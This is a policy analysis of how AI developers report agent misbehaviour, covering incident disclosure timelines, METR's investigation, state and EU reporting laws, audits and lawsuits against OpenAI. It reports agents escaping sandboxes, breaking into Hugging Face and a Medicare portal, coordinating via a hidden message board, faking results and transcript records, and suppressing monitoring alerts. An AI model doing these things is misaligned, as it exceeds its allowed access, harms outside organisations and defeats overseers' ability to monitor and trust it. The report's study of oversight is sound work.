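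In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and decided not to disclose it, Reuters reported in September. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case doesn't clearly fall under the deadlines in the European code of practice, which apply to security breaches and serious harm. Even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty in California's law on frontier AI, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

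OpenAI responded to criticism over the wiki by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports. Safety and alignment staff examine each flagged case and assign it to one of three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. It sets no time limit for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify someone outside the company.

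These tracks sort cases by how much work remains, which indicates little about their severity. The public could learn within a week that a model quietly uploaded a file to get a citation, yet wait indefinitely to learn about an intrusion into someone else's database. A longer wait can make sense because complex cases take longer to understand and victims may need time to secure their systems. But a company could commit to publishing a short notice by a fixed date and filling in the details later, much as OpenAI did with Hugging Face.

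There is still no proper severity scale. In August OpenAI said it was developing one for internal escalation, covering attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaches of other organisations' security controls. Anthropic compares cases more loosely in its accounts of its four break-ins. After widening its search, it said it had found no others "of similar severity", so readers can't tell what a slightly milder case would look like or how many there were.

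METR has sorted incidents by behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | What happens to a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure tracks | How much investigation a case still needs | It can qualify, if someone flags it and reviewers decide to publish |
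| OpenAI's escalation triggers, in development | What the model tried to do and how severe it was | Attempts count, so it should qualify |
| Anthropic's search for further break-ins | Severity similar to the cases already found | A milder case could stay out of the published count |
| The European code of practice | Security breaches and serious harm | It may fall between the categories, as the wiki did |
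| METR's collection | How the agent behaved | It can qualify if METR learns of it |

The failed attempt of 8 May would have scored zero on a scale based on harm. On a scale based only on behaviour, it might have scored nearly the same as the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents also started by looking for a way around a blocked task. Companies probably need both a rating for the damage done and a rating for how far the model went beyond its limits. They should use the second to decide whether to investigate and the first to decide how urgently to warn people outside the company.

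### Notifying the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it took much longer to report another incident. On 18 June 2026, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

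The delay before discovery reflects weak monitoring, but OpenAI chose to wait after that. While it waited, it knew of a problem with a government health system, and the government, which had not been told, could not change passwords, search its own logs or decide whether to warn patients. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations affected by its first three incidents. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had more cases to work through by August, but a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating.

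Notifying a victim and publishing an account of the incident need separate deadlines. A company has some excuse for delaying publication until it understands the incident and has a fix in place, but much less for delaying notice to the victim, who often has evidence the company lacks. OpenAI would have taken longer to understand the July attack if it had finished its own investigation before contacting Hugging Face.

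### What METR and Redwood could see

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions for an outside investigation. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for one more, on whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

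METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the traffic on the main message board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

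About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had earlier concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. But METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. They held back because they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

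According to METR, the problem started with impossible exercises, which ExploitGym's own developers estimate make up 30–40% of the total, and with agents that would go to great lengths to fake a pass. Hiding the answers better might have been enough to fix it if the agents had been trying to get the answers.

Access to the agents' reasoning also revealed more about what they knew. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. That is a fair reading of the evidence Hugging Face had. But the transcripts show agents joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, which Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed.

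#### What they could not check

OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first escapes in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs were also out of scope. METR also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In an earlier post, it had listed those three topics among those such an investigation could cover.

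The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. This was good containment, but it prevented investigators from rerunning the model, which is the most informative kind of test. When Anthropic reran its models from points in the transcripts of its own incidents, it had to withdraw some of its earlier conclusions about what the models believed. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. A company could contain a model and still let investigators run it by keeping one copy, for their use only, in an environment with no outside connection.

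The evidence was not entirely trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked small parts of their own record as experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained the ability to alter it. METR thinks serious tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. Companies should therefore copy logs continuously to a place that the model under test cannot reach, since the originals may be altered before an investigation starts.

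AI agents did much of METR's analysis, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's submission to a private code repository was malicious and deceptively labelled. The investigators say they had no specific evidence that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. It would have been better to use another company's model as a check, although OpenAI might well have refused to let one read its raw transcripts.

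OpenAI and METR published reports on the same day that agree on the main events, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreement between the two organizations did not cover confirming its contents. The reports overlap for about a week in July. For everything else, including the warning signs in May and June, readers must rely on OpenAI's account alone, although its admissions about those weeks are unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

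### Checking the repair

OpenAI's lawyers retained CrowdStrike, a security company, which helped OpenAI validate its key findings. The published reports don't include a separate assessment by CrowdStrike. OpenAI's internal safety group and board committee reviewed the repairs. The other outside review that summer, METR and Redwood's pilot on OpenAI's monitoring, ended about two weeks before OpenAI published its plan.

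An outsider could test the repair fairly easily, first by replaying the July transcripts to see when the new monitors raise an alert. Anthropic did this for its own incidents and found that one of its monitors would still have missed a case. Passing the replay is the minimum to expect, since engineers designed the monitors using those transcripts. A better test would plant new kinds of misbehaviour, preferably at night or on a weekend, and record how long a person takes to stop the run.

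OpenAI now also intends to report some misbehaviour before it has fully fixed it, which is an improvement on its earlier practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* recounts the company's admission that its disclosures had been ad hoc, often because it waited until it could collect several cases or mention them in a system card. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates including 9 August, 9 July and 25 May, so OpenAI had known about those cases for 38, 69 and 114 days when it published its six reports on 16 September. The earliest of the underlying events dated from October 2025. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

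The new targets at least let outsiders measure whether these delays shrink, provided each report gives the dates when the event happened, was discovered and was flagged. Otherwise a company could meet a six-day target by counting from a later date.

### How complete the public record is

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28. Either figure is about a third of the total at most.

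It is unclear what kinds of incident California's count of 80 includes. The complaint's introduction uses the phrase "lost control" without defining it. In a press statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". His office has also written of "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These are different categories, because a model that ignores an instruction to stay offline has escaped control but has not necessarily attacked anyone.

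It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, could count as one incident, one per test run, or one per organisation whose systems the agents used. One of the September reports describes 27 altered summaries as a single case (the match with the number of disclosed incidents is a coincidence). If OpenAI gave investigators a count of events but grouped several events into each published report, that would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

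OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In the statements quoted by CBS News and The Vanguard USA, he neither disputes the figure of 80 nor explains why the public figure is so much lower. OpenAI may have told only the affected organisations about some of the incidents it did not disclose publicly.

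The state has an interest in a large number, and no court has tested its claims. But the two sides largely agree that the public record is incomplete. When OpenAI published its six reports, it said that they were not a comprehensive account of the cases it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's complaint that the full scope remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. An independent auditor could resolve much of this uncertainty without publishing anything sensitive. The auditor would need OpenAI's full list, with the date, model, outside party and severity of each case, and could then publish how many cases fall into each group and how many the public has heard about.

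#### Why more reports may be good news

A rising incident count doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting worse, because the count can also rise when a company detects a larger share of incidents. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in one quarter and the company detects 20% of them, so it counts 20. In the next quarter, better training reduces the number of incidents to 80, but better monitors catch 60% of them, so the company counts 48. A newspaper relying on these counts would report that incidents had more than doubled, when they had fallen by a fifth.

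The January break-in at Anthropic, which the company found in August, shows another way incident counts can mislead. A chart by date of discovery would add it to an already high summer total, although it happened in winter. The amount of work agents do is also growing quickly, and doubling the number of agents would roughly double the number of incidents even if their behavior stayed the same.

A company that wants to claim improvement could run its newest monitor over both old and new transcripts, to measure both periods the same way. It should then give a rate, such as incidents per million agent runs, alongside the count. A count of 80 incidents is not reassuring, but a developer reporting 80 could be safer than one that, like Google in August 2026, had reported none.

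### Databases, shared reports and flaws found by outsiders

Public databases could in principle let people compare companies, but the AI Incident Database collects only events that someone has already made public. Its coverage therefore depends on news coverage, and it can't include an escape that only the developer knows about. METR's collection of 44 cases focuses much more closely on frontier agents but has the same limit. Neither would include the undisclosed incidents among OpenAI's 80, which are probably the ones most worth studying.

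Nobody could use such a database to rank developers, either. It counts incidents but has no denominator for calculating rates, and a company that discloses freely will look worse than one that discloses little.

Companies could instead share reports with one another in confidence. The strongest argument for this is the timeline. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, and OpenAI first described the boards publicly on 5 August, about ten weeks later. In between, on 25–28 July, UK AISI ran the cyber tests in which one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents picked up. A two-paragraph warning in June would have taken OpenAI very little effort and might have prompted UK AISI to look for this.

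Software security has a well-established routine for reporting flaws to a product's maker. OpenAI used it on 6 July to report the flaw in its package service, the day after it found the compromise. AI developers have no comparable routine for telling each other that agents have started to cooperate through shared software. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That helps, but the forum is private and leaves out smaller developers, most evaluators and the public. OpenAI says it wants to develop disclosure criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

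Companies will be franker if they can share reports confidentially, but a report that circulates only among developers puts no pressure on any of them to change. Supporters of confidential sharing tend to play down this drawback. One compromise would be to share the details immediately within a restricted group and publish a summary after a fixed period.

Outsiders find many problems that companies miss or don't disclose. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew of it, and journalists revealed the wiki case. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. Those outsiders were victims or reporters, and nobody could reasonably object to their speaking out. A researcher who looks for flaws in a model is in a weaker position, because probing it may break the company's terms of use. The company could close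 the researcher's account or even sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Such a promise, known as a safe harbour, would be easy to make. But it would bind only the company that made it, and would not protect a researcher whose test reached someone else's systems, as many of the developers' own tests did in 2026.

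It also leaves open whom to tell when a flaw affects many companies' models at once, a question Nicholas Carlini raised at the Stanford workshop. Some researchers have proposed a coordination centre that would accept reports in a standard form and pass them to every affected developer. The centre would still depend on developers to act on the reports. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders had a clear description of the message board from their own monitoring, but they let the run continue.

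## Meeting legal duties to report incidents and submit to audits

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the Hugging Face attack. A California law already required frontier developers to report some incidents to the state, but KQED reported that it did not cover this attack. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law, and the European Union has its own rules. Whether a company has to report a break-in depends mainly on how each law defines an incident, and the American definition leaves out most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

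### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of that act also takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three acts as nearly identical.

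The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that offer sufficiently powerful general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

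| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | The same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
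| What they must report | Death or injury from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's parameters; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
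| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
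| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same; summary from 2028 | The same; summary from 2029 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Audit duty | None | None | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Under the code, outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

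(For an imminent risk, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police.)

The American acts call a reportable event a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds. The first two are unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

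These acts define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Deception is the only part of the definition of a reportable incident that could cover a near miss, because every other part requires actual harm.

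The penalties are small relative to company revenue. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under these acts if they don't. New York's original version allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A European fine could be much larger, since 3% of turnover is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

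#### Promises that become duties

The state acts are stricter about what a company has promised. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside evaluators. None requires them to use any under the framework, and a company could presumably write that it uses none. But a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the act. If a developer writes METR's access into its framework, an attorney general can enforce what was a private arrangement. The developer can later remove the promise, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the promise vague from the start.

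The acts also require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state's office must agree to it.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, or a violation of the state's act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. New York's act has no such protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights. California and Illinois do not list outside evaluators among the recipients, so an employee who described a danger to METR would have to look to other laws for protection. This is a real gap, given the dismissals at OpenAI.

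### When the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it decides that an event meets the definition, and so gain time by delaying that decision. New York nearly wrote this reading into law. In Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72-hour period ran from the company's own determination.

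The final New York text adds a second trigger, learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. It doesn't specify which trigger counts if they fall on different days. The sensible reading is that the earlier one does, because otherwise the addition would have no effect. The question doesn't arise in Illinois, where reasonable belief is the only trigger.

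Each of these deadlines starts when an incident is discovered, not when it happens. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 came to light in August, so the 15 days would have begun then if it had been reportable. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time than one that notices an incident at once, and the state acts require only the monitoring that the company's framework promises.

The acts also don't require a developer to tell the victim. A 72-hour duty to report to an office in New York would not have made OpenAI tell the Australian government any sooner about its agents' access to the Medicare portal. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to notify the victim, depending on what the model took.

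The public will see only the yearly summaries. California's first is due from January 2027, and it may contain little if few incidents have met the definition. The state can share individual reports with other parts of government, and in New York the office must consider sending them to the attorney general.

New York could widen its rules most easily. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can make regulations. The act also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, though whether it could demand reports of near misses is untested. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

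### What an Illinois audit will cover

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers frameworks, published reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the act does not clearly require the auditor to check whether every reportable incident was reported to the state. The auditor can still look at how the company handles incidents, because the company's framework has to describe this.

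The Illinois audit checks compliance, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, but doesn't have to test a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test systems and question the developer's conclusions about risk. An Illinois auditor could find that a company has substantially complied without knowing whether those conclusions are right.

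Auditors have fairly strong access rights. They can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require auditors to work on its premises. METR and Redwood worked under similar physical limits when they examined OpenAI's monitoring, so a useful review is still possible under these conditions, though it is slower.

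The company may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would rule out Accenture's subsidiary Faculty, or whether free computing credits would rule out METR. If regulators read the term broadly, few qualified auditors may be left.

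The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must include the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and main findings, which should make it easier to judge than many voluntary ones. The state can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles it only to a version with the permitted redactions. Yet another provision exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests. The legislature evidently expected the state to hold some, but gave it no clear right in this act to demand them.

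The European code instead requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model itself, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. This comes closer to testing how dangerous the model is, but it isn't an audit of the whole company.

### What registration in California guarantees

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

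Neither law adds the audit duty that SB 53 lacks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. A developer can choose whether to go to a verification organisation. An early version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If later amendments kept that limit, the register will at first matter little to frontier developers, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit.

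Registration should let a client find out who an auditor is and what standards of conduct it has accepted. It can't show whether the auditor had enough access or examined the right things in a particular audit, so readers would still need to see the contract terms.

Approval under SB 813 should mean somewhat more, because the state's Government Operations Agency must set requirements for choosing and regulating verification organisations, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. McNerney's office says these requirements will cover expertise and methods. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has yet to set the requirements, and how much approval means will depend on them.

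The legislature considered a more ambitious design in an earlier version of SB 813. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have published two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it, and written procedures for suspending auditors. Having two sets of standards would at least have let clients distinguish bare legal compliance from good practice.

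### Applying the rules to a break-in

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer tests how well a model can hack. The model escapes its sandbox, enters another company's servers with stolen credentials and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs the other company $2 million. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's staff establish that their model did it.

The three American acts do not require a report on these facts. They list an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, but the damage is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold. The developer lost control of its model, but nobody died or was injured. Nobody accessed a frontier model's parameters. Even if the victim hosted such parameters, as an AI company might, and the intruder copied them, the acts would not require a report unless someone was injured.

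Under the European code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which here means by Saturday 6 March. But the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so it may well not cover an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The developer would also have to decide whether the breach was "serious".

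If the transcripts show that the model disguised its traffic as routine software updates so that the developer's monitor would ignore it, it becomes unclear how the American acts apply. They exempt deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption seems not to apply. The company could reply that avoiding detection is part of hacking, so a hacking test is designed to elicit it. I expect lawyers to disagree about this until a court or regulator settles it.

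The acts also don't define the baseline for a "materially increased" risk. It could be the risk from an earlier model, or the developer's own estimate before the test. A developer that had already rated the model as dangerously capable at hacking could argue that it doesn't have to report the break-in because it demonstrated nothing new.

The table shows how the deadlines change with the facts, assuming that staff learn everything relevant at 9 a.m. on 1 March.

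| What the model did | California | New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied records; nobody was hurt | No report | No report | 6 March, if the breach is serious and the Act covers the model |
| Also disguised its traffic from the developer's monitor | Unclear; 16 March if reportable | Unclear; 9 a.m. on 4 March if reportable | As above |
| Disrupted a hospital's computers, which injured a patient | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March | 3 March if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise probably 6 March |
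| Tried to get in, but a monitor cut the connection | No report, unless it deceived the developer | The same | Probably no report |

If patients in the hospital case are still in danger, all three American acts also require the developer to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March.

New York's act applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a model breaks into a victim's servers in New York while its developer and their computers are in California, someone would have to decide whether the model was "operating" in New York.

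If a contractor such as Irregular had run the test, the developer would still have to report the incident, because the contractor has not trained a frontier model. The contractor could report through the channel that each state must provide for the public, but it wouldn't have to.

One real case comes closer to the definition than the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exemption for evaluations would not cover ordinary internal use, so whether SB 53 required a report would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much risk this demonstrated. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because it would be confidential.

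### Federal law and the White House Accord

Congress could override the state acts, and California's expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The acts also let a state agency designate federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict, which a developer can then follow instead. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept the substitute only if the federal rules also required equivalent independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

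The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order aimed to do so through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement about seven months later. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state acts as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The endorsement makes sense because OpenAI would otherwise face many different state laws, and the acts' shared definition of an incident is not very demanding.

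President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NPR and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The term "auditor or evaluator" is broad, because an evaluator might test one model for a few weeks and never examine the company.

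The outside auditor, whom the company appoints, and the board committee would do most of the checking. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps its standing with the White House, but it would not be fined under the Accord. However, if a company copied the promise into its safety framework, the state acts would require it to comply, and if it misled the public about keeping the promise, a regulator might treat that as deception.

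### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance because it puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. He is also suing under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, so the state can sue over an attack that the company may not have been required to report.

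The two grounds need different evidence. On the nuisance claim, the state says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June may help the state. For the deception claim, the state would have to compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what it knew at the time. Bonta alleges that the company's promises were false because its models ignored instructions, hid misbehaviour from monitors and attacked third parties.

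The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint's title also mentions civil penalties. An order to change practices could matter far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, because a court could in principle set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. This doesn't help it much on foreseeability, because a risk the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, though it may persuade people that the suit is unfair. The company also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but the state complains of unanswered questions and served it with a subpoena in September.

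No court has ruled on any of these claims. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI announced it. That the company knew its safeguards were inadequate, misled the public or created a nuisance remains an allegation. (At least eight other states have sued OpenAI, but over harm that they say its chatbot does to users.)

The suit may also make other developers more guarded about what they publish, because OpenAI's most candid admissions are the most useful to the state. The state acts keep incident reports out of public records, but they don't stop an attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

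The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is at an earlier stage. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted it. Opening an inquiry is not an accusation, and the commission may close it without bringing a case.

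The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can request documents and information, and fine a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A request for information is the mildest of these steps and doesn't imply that a company broke the law. But the Commission can act without a company's invitation, so a company that receives a request can't set the terms as OpenAI did with Transluce.

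## Turning findings into company decisions

The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but no policy or agreement published by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives an external evaluator that power. Evaluators can report a problem, and some can publish it, but the company's executives decide whether training or a release goes ahead. The effect of a finding therefore depends on the people who receive it, and often nobody is required to respond.

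### Who decides

At Anthropic, most findings feed into the risk report. Under the company's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They see any outside comments that have arrived by then.

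Afterwards they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. A risk report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if an important part of its argument is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic brings in external reviewers late. It sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments could arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, which executives have already approved. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review, and may require this later. It expects to spend some time on reviewers' questions, but the policy doesn't require it to respond to their recommendations.

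Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes its own analysis of the risks, but the policy's rules on external review don't cover that analysis.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then recommends to senior leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that management makes the final decision. Management has also reserved the option to adjust OpenAI's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

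### Where outside input is compulsory

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its own policy requires outside review | When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks | OpenAI decides when to involve outsiders | Its early policy expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight |
| What else outsiders may do | Review other risk reports; comment on drafts | Check OpenAI's claims or add evidence | Test models by agreement, as UK AISI has |
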